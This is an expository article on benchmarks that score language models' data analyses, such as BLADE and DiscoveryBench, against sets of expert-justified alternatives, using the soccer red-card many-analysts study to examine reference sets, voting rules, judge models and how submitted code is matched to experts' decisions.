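# Benchmarks that score language models' data analysis against sets of expert-justified alternatives

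## What the benchmarks ask of a model, and why one answer key is not enough

A data analysis benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task gives a language model a dataset and a question to answer with it. In many of these benchmarks, every task has one correct answer, which a program can check. Others take their questions from published science, where competent analysts may analyze the same data differently and reach different results. Researchers have closely studied one such question, whether soccer players with dark skin are more likely than players with light skin to receive red cards.

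Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) put that question to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. It is a many-analysts study, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. The data came from a sports statistics company and covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and gives the number of matches they shared and the number of red cards the referee showed that player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, which were available for only 1,586 of the players.

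Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive association between darker skin and red cards, and the other nine found no significant association. The organisers expressed all the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no association and values above 1 mean that players with darker skin have higher odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The table uses seven of the teams to illustrate how the spread relates to the methods. Covariates are other characteristics that the analysis holds constant, and the table's count of them excludes the number of games, which every team used.

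| Team | Statistical model | Covariates | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 2 | 0.89 (0.49 to 1.60) |
| 17 | Bayesian logistic regression | 2 | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.18) |
| 11 | Multiple linear regression | 4 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.49) |
| 23 | Mixed-model logistic regression | 2 | 1.31 (1.10 to 1.56) |
| 9 | Mixed-effects model with a logit link | 2 | 1.48 (1.20 to 1.84) |
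| 21 | Tobit regression | 3 | 2.88 (1.03 to 11.47) |
| 27 | Poisson regression | 1 | 2.93 (0.11 to 78.66) |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates overstates the disagreement. Both have intervals that include 1, and 24 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.02 and 1.48. But some of the disagreement is real. Teams 9 and 17 both fitted logistic models with two covariates and allowed for differences between individual players or referees, yet their intervals do not overlap.

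Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that poor work by some teams explained the differences in results. The nine teams with the most statistical training reported a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much. Before anyone knew the results, the teams rated one another's methods. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for highly rated methods and 1.28 for the others. Later, analysts with expertise in each technique looked for specific statistical problems, and the problems they found were almost uncorrelated with the size of the estimate (r = 0.06). With 29 teams, that correlation is imprecise (interval −0.35 to 0.31), so quality may still have had a modest influence. Each team had already had the chance to revise its plan after a round of peer comments, which should, if anything, have made the analyses more similar.

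Most of the remaining difference between analyses is legitimate divergence, meaning that it comes from defensible choices rather than from errors or from answering different questions. Even for this one dataset, it is hard to tell a defensible choice from an error or from a choice that changes the question.

An open dispute arose over whether controlling for a player's club and league was a defensible choice or an error. The data record each player's club and league only at the time of collection, but count red cards over the player's whole career. The leader of one team noticed that controlling for club and league might explain some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep. One co-author, Daniel Molden, strongly disagreed with that decision. He argued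 that about 150 to 200 players per league move each year, so using a single year's club and league was a major mistake rather than a defensible choice. Anyone listing acceptable analyses for these data has to decide whether to include those that control for club and league.

The other boundary concerns the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. A team that controls for playing position estimates the association among players in the same position. Three teams used no covariates beyond the number of games, so their estimates describe the association across all positions. The two quantities can differ even if no team made a mistake, and the question about red cards, as worded, does not specify which one to estimate.

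### The decisions in one analysis

An analysis decision is a single choice that an analyst makes when working with data. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that includes the soccer question, sorts these decisions into three kinds. An analyst working with the red-card data has to make decisions of all three kinds.

Conceptual variables are the ideas an analysis is about, before the analyst matches them to columns of data. The question already includes two, skin tone as the independent variable and red cards as the dependent variable. The analyst has to choose the control variables, which takes some knowledge of the sport. A referee may see a foul by a physically imposing player as more dangerous, which makes physicality a candidate. Defenders may commit more serious fouls than forwards, which would make position another. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.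 Apart from the number of games, position was the only covariate that more than half of the teams included.

The table has no column for physicality, but the analyst may combine height and weight into body mass index and use that as the measure. A step that changes the data table like this is a transformation. Other necessary transformations are less obvious. The two raters may score a player's skin tone differently, so the analyst can average their scores or use one of them. Players without a photograph have no score, so the analyst must drop them or fill in the missing values. The rows can stay as pairs of player and referee, or the analyst can add them up to one row per player, which discards which referee showed each card.

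The analyst must then choose a statistical model. Fifteen teams used logistic models, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. Six used Poisson models, which are made for counts, six used linear models, and two used other methods. The analyst must also decide how to handle rows that are not independent because the same player and the same referee appear in many of them. Five teams made no allowance for this. In BLADE, a modelling decision is the type of model together with its variables, so two logistic regressions with different controls count as two decisions.

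The kinds depend on one another. An analyst who never thinks of physicality will not compute body mass index, and one who has aggregated the data into one row per player can no longer fit a model with a term for each referee.

### What a benchmark can leave open

Gu and colleagues compare the soccer question with tasks from earlier benchmarks. One task, from DABench, is to compute the mean fare from a table of passengers. The answer key holds a single number, 34.65. Two competent people will write different code for this but get the same result, so a program can grade an answer by comparing it with the key.

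For the soccer question, a key of that sort would have to hold one team's estimate, and nearly all the other teams would fail. A looser key could check only the direction and significance of the effect. Twenty of the 29 teams would then pass, although the peer ratings give no reason to think they had done better work than the nine that failed. A key loose enough to pass all 29, such as "no significant negative association", would also pass much careless work. All three keys check only the conclusion of an analysis, which carries little information about how sound the analysis was.

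A benchmark can allow for this in three places: the individual decisions, the route (the whole series of decisions that leads to a conclusion) and the conclusion. Accepting alternatives in one place does not mean accepting them in the others. Team 8 fitted a negative binomial model with no covariates, Team 32 fitted a model for binary outcomes with one covariate, and both got an odds ratio of 1.39. A benchmark that checks only the conclusion would treat the two analyses alike, but one that checks decisions would need to have both models on its list.

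BLADE evaluates the decisions made in an analysis. It has 12 datasets, each with a research question and a reference set of all the decisions that the benchmark counts as correct. Experts who had independently analysed the data judged which decisions had sound theoretical or statistical support, and these are called justifiable decisions. There are 536 in total, made up of 118 conceptual variables, 246 transformations and 172 modelling decisions. The soccer question accounts for a quarter of them, with 16 conceptual variables, 77 transformations and 41 modelling decisions.

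For each question, a model must submit one artifact per kind of decision. The first is a list of conceptual variables, with each variable's role and the column that represents it. The second is code that transforms the table, and the third is code that specifies the statistical model. In a sample submission that Gu and colleagues print for the soccer question, skin tone is the independent variable, red cards are the dependent variable, and the number of games is the only control. The benchmark then checks whether each decision appears in the reference set.

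BLADE therefore allows for different decisions, and different routes through the analysis, only as far as the experts' reference set covers them. A sound route built from steps the experts did not think of would earn little. The benchmark does not score the conclusion at all, so a model could specify an excellent analysis of the red-card data, interpret the output as showing the opposite of what it does, and lose no points. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation, explaining that the interpretation of a result can depend on the analyst's view of the problem.

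*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) contains 264 tasks drawn from more than 20 published papers in fields such as sociology, biology and economics, plus 903 synthetic tasks. It treats a finding as a statement with three parts, which are the context in which it holds, the variables involved, and the relationship between them. Each task hides one part, and the model must supply it. One finding, for example, is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). In the task built from it, the model gets the data and must say how the effect compares between the sexes. The model answers with a hypothesis in plain language, which is scored on how closely it agrees with the original finding.

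DiscoveryBench accepts one right answer per task, called the gold hypothesis, rather than a set of alternatives. The gold hypothesis is either a published finding or one that Majumder and colleagues derived from the same data while reproducing the published work. They wrote each question so that it "leads to only one answer". They deliberately left the route to that answer open, because more than one series of steps may lead to the same hypothesis, and the scoring does not check individual decisions. If the soccer question were a DiscoveryBench task with a positive association as its gold hypothesis, Teams 8 and 32 would both do well. Team 17, with its estimate of 0.96, would be marked wrong on the relationship, whatever the merits of its model. Narrow questions reduce this risk because they settle in advance many of the choices on which the soccer teams differed, but they do not remove it.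 An analyst still has to decide how to measure socioeconomic status, and the two published effects are not far apart.

### Agents, runs and judge models

A language model can attempt such a task in two ways. In what BLADE calls the one-turn setting, it reads the question and a description of the data, then writes the whole analysis at once without seeing what its code does. In the other, it works as an agent, which means it can run code, see the result and decide its next step. BLADE's agent works in a computational notebook and has up to ten steps to look at the columns, notice missing values and change its plan before it submits. This matters for questions like the soccer one, where several decisions depend on details found only in the data. DiscoveryBench also tests agents, along with a simpler setup in which the model writes all its code at once and then states a hypothesis based on the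 output.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may control for position in one run and leave it out in the next. For BLADE, Gu and colleagues increased this randomness and recorded 40 runs per model and dataset in the one-turn setting and 20 for the agent. Repeated runs let them check whether a model finds many of the justifiable analyses or produces the same one every time, which a single run cannot show. The design resembles a many-analysts study in which one model replaces all the teams.

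A model's answer may mean the same as an expert's but be worded differently, such as "how physically imposing the player is" for "player physicality". Both benchmarks therefore use a judge model, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same or, in some other benchmarks, whether an analysis is sound. BLADE uses GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to match conceptual variables and statistical models, and to break submitted code into separate steps, which a program then compares with the experts' steps. DiscoveryBench uses a version of GPT-4 to split each hypothesis into its parts and compare them with those of the gold hypothesis. The judge model's mistakes directly affect the score. If it fails to recognise a justifiable decision, that decision counts against the model under test just as an unjustifiable one would.

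## Collecting alternative analyses and deciding which are justified

The quality of BLADE's reference set depends on who listed the alternatives and how they chose which to keep. Gu and colleagues built the set in five steps. They chose the questions, had analysts work on them independently, asked GPT-4 for further alternatives, had the analysts judge one another's proposals and GPT-4's, and held a discussion to reach consensus.

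### Choosing the questions

Gu and colleagues wanted clearly documented datasets complex enough that an analyst would have to tell defensible choices from indefensible ones. They took all 12 from published research. The research questions include whether people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously, whether a simplified web page layout helps people with dyslexia read faster, and how age, sex and help from another chimpanzee affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts.

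Eight of the 12 datasets also have a statistics textbook among their listed sources. Only the soccer question has a many-analysts study among its sources. Gu and colleagues list no comparable record of how independent teams analyze the data for the other 11, so those alternatives had to come from BLADE's own analysts and GPT-4.

### From independent analyses to a reference set

BLADE's eleven analysts began with tutorials, a toy example and question-and-answer sessions. They also looked at examples from many-analysts studies, so that they would share an idea of what a justifiable alternative looks like. One example was the soccer study, so the analysts may have known how some of the 29 teams had handled its question before they worked on it themselves.

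For each dataset, the analysts received the research question, the data and a description of every column. They worked independently in whatever software they preferred and recorded all their decisions in an interface that checked their entries.

Gu and colleagues then used GPT-4 to add to the list. In one prompt, they gave it the question, a summary of the data and the conceptual variables an analyst had already named, and asked for a different one. In a second prompt, they gave it a conceptual variable and the existing ways of computing it, and asked for a distinct alternative. Both prompts let GPT-4 answer that no reasonable option was left. The researchers didn't ask for statistical models in either prompt, so the modelling decisions appear to come from the analysts alone.

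In the review stage, each analyst labelled about 40 of GPT-4's examples per dataset as justifiable or not justifiable, and judged the other analysts' decisions. Analysts could add new decisions if a colleague's work or the model's output gave them an idea. Finally, the whole group met to discuss the decisions, resolve ambiguities and agree on a common list.

The 536 resulting decisions include 11 conceptual variables, 19 transformations and 31 modelling decisions for the chimpanzee question, and 18, 24 and 12 for the dyslexia question. The soccer question has 77 transformations, more than three times as many as either of the others. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the soccer data really allow more choices or the analysts searched harder there, with the published study as a guide.

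### How far the analysts agreed

The analysts agreed with 75% of the transformations and 80% of the conceptual variables that their colleagues proposed, but with only 27% of the transformations and 13% of the conceptual variables that GPT-4 proposed. Gu and colleagues take the low agreement with GPT-4 as a sign of where language models need to improve.

This comparison is less fair to GPT-4 than it looks, because the analysts had already listed the choices that came to mind first, and GPT-4 was then asked for something different from all of them. A human analyst asked to add to a colleague's finished list would probably also do worse than the colleague.

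Some of GPT-4's proposals may have had low agreement because they were bad and nearly every analyst rejected them, which would show a weakness in the model. Others may have divided the analysts, which would show that the analysts had not settled what was defensible. The published percentages do not separate the two groups.

The high figures should also be read with some caution, because analysts who approve most proposals will often agree by chance. If the rates describe pairs of analysts, two analysts who each approved 85% of the proposals at random would still agree on about 75% of them. Gu and colleagues report no agreement rate for the modelling decisions, which make up nearly a third of the reference set.

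### What a unanimity rule does

Gu and colleagues give no numerical threshold for including a decision in the reference set. They report that the analysts unanimously approved fewer than a third of GPT-4's proposals, and that many of the proposals with less agreement did not make the final list. A procedure that ends in consensus works much like a unanimity rule, since one firm objection can keep a decision out.

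Suppose five analysts vote independently, and each approves a sound decision 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time.

| Votes needed | Sound decisions admitted | Unsound decisions admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 16% |

Requiring unanimity excludes almost all unsound decisions, but it also rejects two in five sound ones. A larger panel would reject more of the sound decisions, and ten analysts would unanimously accept only 35% of them.

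The losses would mostly be choices that depend on knowing the subject, such as how referees work or how primates lose their teeth. Any trained analyst will recognise a choice that every statistics course teaches, but one that needs subject knowledge may have only one supporter on the panel. Discussion lets a lone supporter try to persuade the others, though it may also lead that analyst to give way.

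A minority can also be right to object to a decision. In the soccer study, for example, Daniel Molden objected to controlling for a player's club and league. Requiring unanimity would have kept that decision off the list, while a majority vote could have let it in. Excluding it would have been correct if Molden was right, but if he was wrong, models would lose points for a justifiable decision because one person objected.

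BLADE includes 188 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can recognise a justifiable decision without having to produce one. Of these, 168 are about transformations and 20 are about conceptual variables. Each asks for the most or least justifiable option and has one correct answer. For these questions, Gu and colleagues explicitly required all the experts to agree before labelling a decision justifiable, but only a majority to label it unjustifiable.

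The two labels use different thresholds. With five analysts, a decision counts as justifiable if all five accept it. If three or four accept it, it gets no label and does not appear in the questions. If only two accept it, it counts as unjustifiable and can appear in the questions, although two trained analysts would defend it. For the transformation questions, Gu and colleagues also took wrong options from transformations that measure a different conceptual variable, and they describe these as easier.

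A model can therefore score well by telling clear cases apart. The questions don't test how it would treat decisions that divide competent analysts, such as whether to control for club in the soccer data. A model that is confident about everything may do as well as one that can identify disputed choices. A benchmark builder could test this by keeping the individual votes and checking whether a model's confidence in a decision rises with the share of analysts who accepted it.

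### Who the experts were

Gu and colleagues recruited the analysts through open calls on social media and through personal connections. They selected candidates by CV and then by a screening task that required a detailed analysis report. Those who completed the work became co-authors, which gave them a reason to work carefully.

Seven of the 11 were graduate students, five doctoral and two master's. Four of the seven were studying statistics, and the others were in health informatics, communications, and educational measurement and evaluation. The remaining four worked in industry, three as data scientists and one as a quantitative researcher in finance. They reported four to eight years of experience in data analysis, with an average of six.

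These backgrounds suit many of the judgements in BLADE, such as whether a Poisson model fits a count or whether an analyst may drop rows with missing values. They are less suited to judging the subject matter of the data. Three of the 12 questions come from evolutionary biology, and none of the analysts listed an occupation in that field. But those who work in finance may know something about mortgage lending, and a doctoral student in educational measurement may know about teaching evaluations.

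The gap matters most for conceptual variables, because the choice of controls depends on what causes what. A primatologist might name a control that a statistician would not think of, or reject one that looks harmless. When 11 generalists agree about such a variable, they may all be relying on the same common-sense assumptions about the subject.

### When an alternative is justified

Analysts need criteria to vote by. For BLADE's standard of theoretical or statistical support, Gu and colleagues cite work on specification curves. A specification is one complete version of an analysis, and a specification curve shows the results of all the reasonable versions together. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets three conditions for a reasonable specification. It must be consistent with the theory under test, analysts must expect it to be statistically valid, and it must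 not duplicate another specification in the set, as using the logarithm of x + 1.1 nearly duplicates using the logarithm of x + 1.

To build the set, the researcher lists every decision that leads from the hypothesis to a statistical test and the reasonable options for each, combines the options, and removes invalid or redundant combinations. Simonsohn and colleagues applied this method to the data on hurricane names, which BLADE also uses. Five major decisions produced 1,728 reasonable specifications.

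They did not expect everyone to accept the same list. Competent researchers often disagree about which specifications are valid, and published objections to the hurricane study already conflicted. One critic said the model should include an interaction between the storm's intensity and the damage in dollars, while two others said the damage should not be in the model at all. A specification curve shows whether two researchers disagree about what is valid or merely reported different results from similar lists, but it can't establish whose list is right.

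Written reasons make such a disagreement easier to examine. In the supplement to *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) explain each of their choices for the hurricane data. They left out a model designed for data with many zeros because only about 10% of the storms caused no deaths. They included a linear regression of the logarithm of deaths, although it had been discouraged in another paper, because linear models tolerate many violations of their assumptions. They also left out tropical storms and hurricanes in other parts of the world. They thought it would be sensible to include these, but the data in most papers cannot be extended so easily. That exclusion is a matter of convenience, so a language model that proposed adding tropical storms would have made a good suggestion.

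A list of reasonable options may still treat better and worse choices as equals. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, criticise researchers for calling alternatives arbitrary without checking whether they are equivalent. They describe three ways in which alternatives can differ:

- **Measurement.** One measure may capture a concept better than another. If four measures each correlate at 0.60 with the concept, their sum correlates with it at 0.83, so using just one of them is a worse choice.
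- **The effect itself.** Adding or removing a control variable can change the quantity that the analysis estimates, or add bias to the estimate.
- **Power and precision.** Rules for excluding data can leave very different amounts of it. In one study that they cite, the sample ranged from 114 to 300 people depending on the rule.

The two skin-tone ratings in the soccer data show how the measurement criterion works. Averaging them should be better than using one, because some of the raters' errors cancel out. The gain can be measured as reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is signal rather than noise. The ratings correlate at 0.92, so a single rating has a reliability of 0.92, and the standard formula gives about 0.96 for the average. That difference is small enough to accept both options. If the raters had agreed much less, a panel would have had reason to accept only the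 average.

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three kinds by the outcome of these checks. In the first, the alternatives are equivalent in practice, and an analyst can choose freely among them. In the second, they are not equivalent, and some are objectively better justified than others. In the third, nobody knows enough to tell whether they are equivalent, and the researcher should examine them separately.

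Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation has a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimated effect was 0.01, far below the true 0.20, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant. After judging each decision on its merits, they kept 12 specifications, in two separate sets of six.

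A variable for fatigue made two sets of analyses necessary. If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue contributes to depression, an analyst who wants the direct effect of inflammation should control for fatigue. But if inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it biases the estimate. The data fit both accounts equally well, so analysts cannot use them to determine which is right. A single list would mix analyses with incompatible assumptions.

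BLADE's labels cannot record this kind of uncertainty. An analyst must label controlling for fatigue as either justifiable or unjustifiable, although the right label depends on an assumption about causes. The labels also do not rank the decisions that the panel accepts, so a model gets the same credit for a barely acceptable measure as for the best one.

### Different answers or different questions

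In 2021, two sociologists at LMU Munich published a reanalysis of the soccer data, and Gu and colleagues list it among the sources for their soccer question. The sociologists argue that the 29 teams' results differed mainly because the research question was unclear. If they are right, much of the spread came from teams answering different questions and was not legitimate divergence.

They found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports. Some teams took it literally and estimated the overall difference in red cards between players with darker and lighter skin, which requires no control variables. Most asked about discrimination, meaning the difference that remains between players with similar positions, playing time and other relevant characteristics. Others looked for the model that best explained red cards and checked whether it included skin tone. A few tried unusual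 methods to widen the range of results.

Whether a control variable is justified can depend on how the research question is interpreted. The number of goals a player has scored might improve a model meant to explain red cards. In a study of discrimination, however, controlling for goals biases the estimated effect because red cards reduce goals. A player who is sent off cannot score for the rest of that match and misses the next one.

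The sociologists could not group all the teams by question, since most teams never stated one in their reports. They chose the question about discrimination and ran every combination of the modeling choices they considered reasonable for it. Age, height and weight could each be left out, linear or quadratic. Position could be left out or divided into 5 or 12 categories. The model could include club, country or neither, and it could include or leave out the share of matches won. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models.

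All 486 odds ratios were above 1, with a median of 1.28, and 68% were statistically significant. Their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original 29 teams. Among the ten teams that the sociologists were certain had studied discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10.

These figures only partly support the argument. The two original estimates near 2.9 account for most of the variance behind the 0.45. The reanalysis also used logistic regression and the average skin-tone rating throughout, whereas the teams had varied both the statistical model and the treatment of the data. Some of the 486 models have no controls and so answer the literal question. The results of those models fall in the same narrow range as the rest, so moving from the literal question to the one about discrimination changes the estimate little in these data. The figures for the ten teams are more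 direct evidence, although the group is small.

The reanalysis does show that analysts can agree once they fix the question and the type of model. The most influential remaining choice was whether to control for club. Controlling for it lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. The sociologists themselves were unsure whether to include that control, and it is one of the controls Molden had objected to.

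BLADE gives models the soccer question in nearly the same words the original organisers used. Its reference set for the question is a single collection, so it can contain both an analysis without controls and one that controls for position, without any note that the two may estimate different quantities. A model can then earn credit for a decision that fits one interpretation of the question while the rest of its analysis follows another.

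Some of BLADE's other questions are more precise. One is whether modern humans lose more teeth than other primates after accounting for age, sex and the type of tooth. The question of how gender affects mortgage approval doesn't specify whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar finances. A benchmark builder can specify the estimand in the question, as the one on tooth loss largely does, or keep a separate list of justifiable decisions for each interpretation.

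An estimate can be wrong even when the question is precise and everyone agrees on the analysis. The sociologists calculated that the soccer result would lose its statistical significance after accounting for a missing variable with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards. They thought it fairly likely that such variables exist, and suggested exact minutes played as one. Analysts can only approve decisions that the available columns allow, so "justifiable" in a benchmark means justifiable with the data provided.

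### Testing whether the list is complete

A reference set can be sound and still leave out many good decisions. Gu and colleagues report how much the analysts agreed on the listed decisions, but not a test of how many justifiable decisions the list omits. A benchmark builder could estimate this by holding out one analyst at a time and counting how many of that analyst's accepted decisions the others had already listed.

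In this invented example, five analysts work on one question and the panel accepts ten different decisions, numbered 1 to 10.

| Analyst held out | Accepted decisions | Already listed by the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 3 of 4 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 4 of 5 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 23 entries | 18 of 23 (78%) |

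On average, a list from four analysts misses 22% of what a fifth would justifiably do. A quick way to get this figure is to divide the number of decisions that only one analyst made (five, numbered 6 to 10) by the total number of entries. Adding the analysts in order from A to E makes the list grow from five decisions to six, seven, eight and then ten. Since the last analyst still added decisions, a sixth would probably add more.

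The test is meaningful only if the builder uses the decisions that analysts recorded before they saw one another's work. In BLADE, analysts could add decisions during the review, so the final lists overlap more than the independent ones did. The builder would also have to remove any GPT-4 proposals that were based on the held-out analyst's own decisions.

Voting can improve the test result without making the list more complete. Suppose one colleague objects to decisions 7, 9 and 10, and a unanimity rule removes them. The others had already listed 18 of the 20 remaining entries, so the figure rises from 78% to 90%, although nobody has found anything new. If the three decisions were sound, removing them made the list less complete. Running the test both before and after the vote would show how the vote affected the figure.

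Holding out one analyst also shows only what another analyst of the same kind would add. Eleven people with similar training may choose almost the same analyses and still miss what a specialist would do. A builder could check for this by holding out a whole group, such as everyone who studied statistics, or by asking someone from the field to analyse the data without seeing the list. For the soccer question, a builder could use the 29 teams as an outside panel and count how many of their defensible models appear among BLADE's 41 modelling decisions for that question. Because BLADE's analysts had seen that study during training, the count would somewhat overstate how many of the outside panel's models they would have found on their own.

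Data from newer many-analysts studies could be used for more of these tests. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data for each claim, and peers then assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate. Five analysts are enough to run the hold-out test on each claim, which would show whether some kinds of question need a much larger panel than others.

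## Matching a model's analysis to the experts' decisions

A reference set is useful only if the benchmark can detect the experts' decisions in a model's answer. Analysts can write different code for the same decision, or nearly the same code for different decisions. BLADE converts the experts' analyses and the model's submission into a common format, then compares them part by part.

A submission consists of a list of conceptual variables and two functions. The transformation function turns the original table into one with every column the statistical model needs, and the modelling function fits the model to that table.

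Gu and colleagues tell the models to use exactly the same column names in the list and in the modelling code. A program can then trace an idea such as physicality from its description to the column that measures it, and then to the statistical model that uses that column.

### Conceptual variables

A submitted variable matches one of the experts' variables if it has the same role (independent, dependent or control) and the same meaning. GPT-4o compares the meanings. It receives the research question, a summary of the data and both lists of variables, and returns the pairs it classifies as similar, each with a reason and a rating from 5 to 10. Gu and colleagues adapted this procedure from earlier work on matching comments in academic reviews.

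The rating scale combines what a variable means with how an analyst would measure it. Two variables get a 6 if they address a similar concept but might be measured differently, and an 8 if they would also be measured similarly. Suppose the experts list "player physicality", measured by body mass index, and a model lists "the player's build", measured by weight alone. GPT-4o could reasonably give this pair a 6. Gu and colleagues do not state the lowest rating that counts as a match. If it is 6, the model gets credit for identifying physicality, and the transformation score separately assesses how it measured it. If it is 8, the model could lose credit twice for one difference in measurement.

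The rule about roles can also treat statistically identical analyses as different. For the chimpanzee question, an expert would probably label age, sex and help from another chimpanzee all as independent variables. A model might label help as the independent variable and the other two as controls. Both would fit the same regression and get the same three coefficients, but the model's age and sex variables would not match the expert's.

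The submission format lets a model mark a control variable as a moderator, which is a variable that changes the effect of another. In the worked example that models see in the one-turn setting, a woman's relationship status moderates the effect of fertility on religiosity. But the formal definition that Gu and colleagues use to match conceptual variables includes only the description, the role and the columns. By that definition, a model that marks player position as a moderator, so that skin tone can matter more for defenders than for forwards, gets the same credit for position as a model that only controls for it.

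### From code to a graph

Matching transformations is harder because code can do the same thing in many ways. BLADE therefore breaks the code into small steps, each described by one of seven verbs. Gu and colleagues based these verbs on existing software for handling tables and checked that the verbs cover every decision in the benchmark. The soccer examples here are invented.

| Verb | What the step does | Example |
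|---|---|---|
| Derive | Computes a new column | Body mass index from height and weight |
| Filter | Keeps rows that meet a condition | Rows with a skin-tone rating |
| Slice | Keeps rows by their place in the table | The first 1,000 rows |
| Group by | Collects rows that share a value | All the rows for one player |
| De-duplicate | Removes repeated rows | A player and referee pair entered twice |
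| Impute | Fills in missing values | The average rating for an unrated player |
| Roll up | Summarises each group | A player's total red cards |

GPT-4o does the conversion by rewriting the model's transformation function as a list of small functions, each of which performs one step and records which columns it used and which it changed. It is prompted to add no new code and to leave out any statistical modelling. The prompt's list of verbs differs slightly from the published one, with sorting the table in place of slicing it. That probably affects few analyses, since an analyst can usually write a slice as a filter.

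A program then builds a graph with nodes for steps and nodes for columns. An arrow runs from a column to each step that needs it, and from a step to each column it changes. Changing a column creates a new column node, so the graph keeps both the old and new values. Every column node except those for the original data has exactly one step leading into it.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with code for the soccer question. Step 1 averages the two skin-tone ratings into a column called r_avg. Step 2 prepares a column called rpg, which seems to stand for red cards per game. Step 3 filters the rows using both columns. Later steps group the remaining rows and compute a column called rdcards. Steps 1 and 2 do not use each other's results, so no path in the graph connects one to the other. Both lead into step 3. An analyst who computes rpg first and averages the ratings second will produce exactly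 the same graph, and the program has no difference in order to penalise. (If rpg does mean red cards per game, the filter selects rows by the outcome under study, which would be hard to defend in a real analysis. The code is useful here as an illustration of the matching rules.)

The graph removes differences in order only between steps that do not depend on each other. A filter removes rows from every column in the table, so every later step depends on it. If one analyst drops the players without ratings and then averages the ratings, and another averages first and then drops the players, they get the same table but different graphs.

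For each research question, the experts' alternatives form a collection of graphs, one for each distinct series of transformations. For example, one graph might include the filter in step 3 while another leaves it out. The program compares the submitted graph with each of these graphs and counts a step as matched if it matches in any of them. A model can therefore get credit for steps from different experts' routes, even if no expert would have combined those steps.

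### Matching by column values

BLADE compares the graphs under two rules. The first, value matching, looks for a column in the submission whose values match those of a column in an expert's graph, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it finds one, it credits the step that produced the column and every earlier step that led to it.

This gives partial credit. Suppose a submission leaves out step 6 of the soccer code but computes rdcards correctly. Gu and colleagues reason that the model must have done steps 1 to 5 correctly to get those values, so it earns credit for all five, even if it used different commands from the expert.

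The weakness is that small differences count as complete failures. In this invented example, four rows reach step 3 with their averages and rates already computed, and three analysts apply different conditions to rpg.

| Row | r_avg | rpg | Above 0.5 | Above 0.45 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.00 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| B | 3.0 | 0.50 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| C | 4.5 | 0.67 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
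| D | 2.0 | 0.00 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

An expert who keeps rows above 0.5 gets an r_avg column of 1.5 and 4.5. A model that keeps rows above 0.45 gets 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. Because the columns differ, the model gets no credit for the filter under value matching, although the two filters are much the same. Row B causes the difference, and rows like it would be common if rpg is a rate for each player-referee pair, since one red card in two shared matches gives exactly 0.5. The model still gets credit for steps 1 and 2 because its columns matched the expert's before the filter. But the totals it computes from the filtered rows will probably differ too, and then it also loses credit for the later steps.

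Changes of scale cause the same problem. The soccer data give height in centimetres. If the experts convert it to metres to compute body mass index and a model does not, the model's values will be 10,000 times smaller. The two columns will not match, even though an ordinary regression gives the same estimate for skin tone whichever one it controls for.

Value matching can also credit a step that it should not. Most player-referee pairs have no red cards, so a model's filter may happen to remove only rows without any. If every player still has at least one row, each player's red card total does not change. An expert who never filtered would have an identical rdcards column, and value matching would credit the model's filter because it comes before a correct column. The players' game totals and any estimates that depended on them would be wrong. Gu and colleagues accept that other columns may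 differ in such a case, and treat one matching column as sufficient evidence.

That evidence is usually strong in a table with thousands of rows, because a column is unlikely to match by accident. It is weaker when an analysis has reduced the data to a few groups, or when most of a column's values are zero.

### Matching by verb and columns

Gu and colleagues added a looser rule, called fuzzy graph matching, because value matching may be too strict. This rule doesn't compare the numbers. Each step is labelled with its verb and the columns it uses, so the label for step 3 is "filter" with rpg and r_avg. Two steps match if they have the same label and the same structure of labelled steps and columns leading up to them. In Gu and colleagues' example, a filter at 0.45 therefore matches a filter at 0.5.

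The label also omits the direction of the condition. A filter that kept rows with an rpg below 0.5 would have the same verb and columns as the expert's, so by this definition the two would match. In the invented example, that filter keeps only row D, which the expert dropped. This is an inference from the published definition, as Gu and colleagues do not discuss filters with opposite conditions. They have released the scoring package, so a user could test this inference with two files that differ only in the comparison sign.

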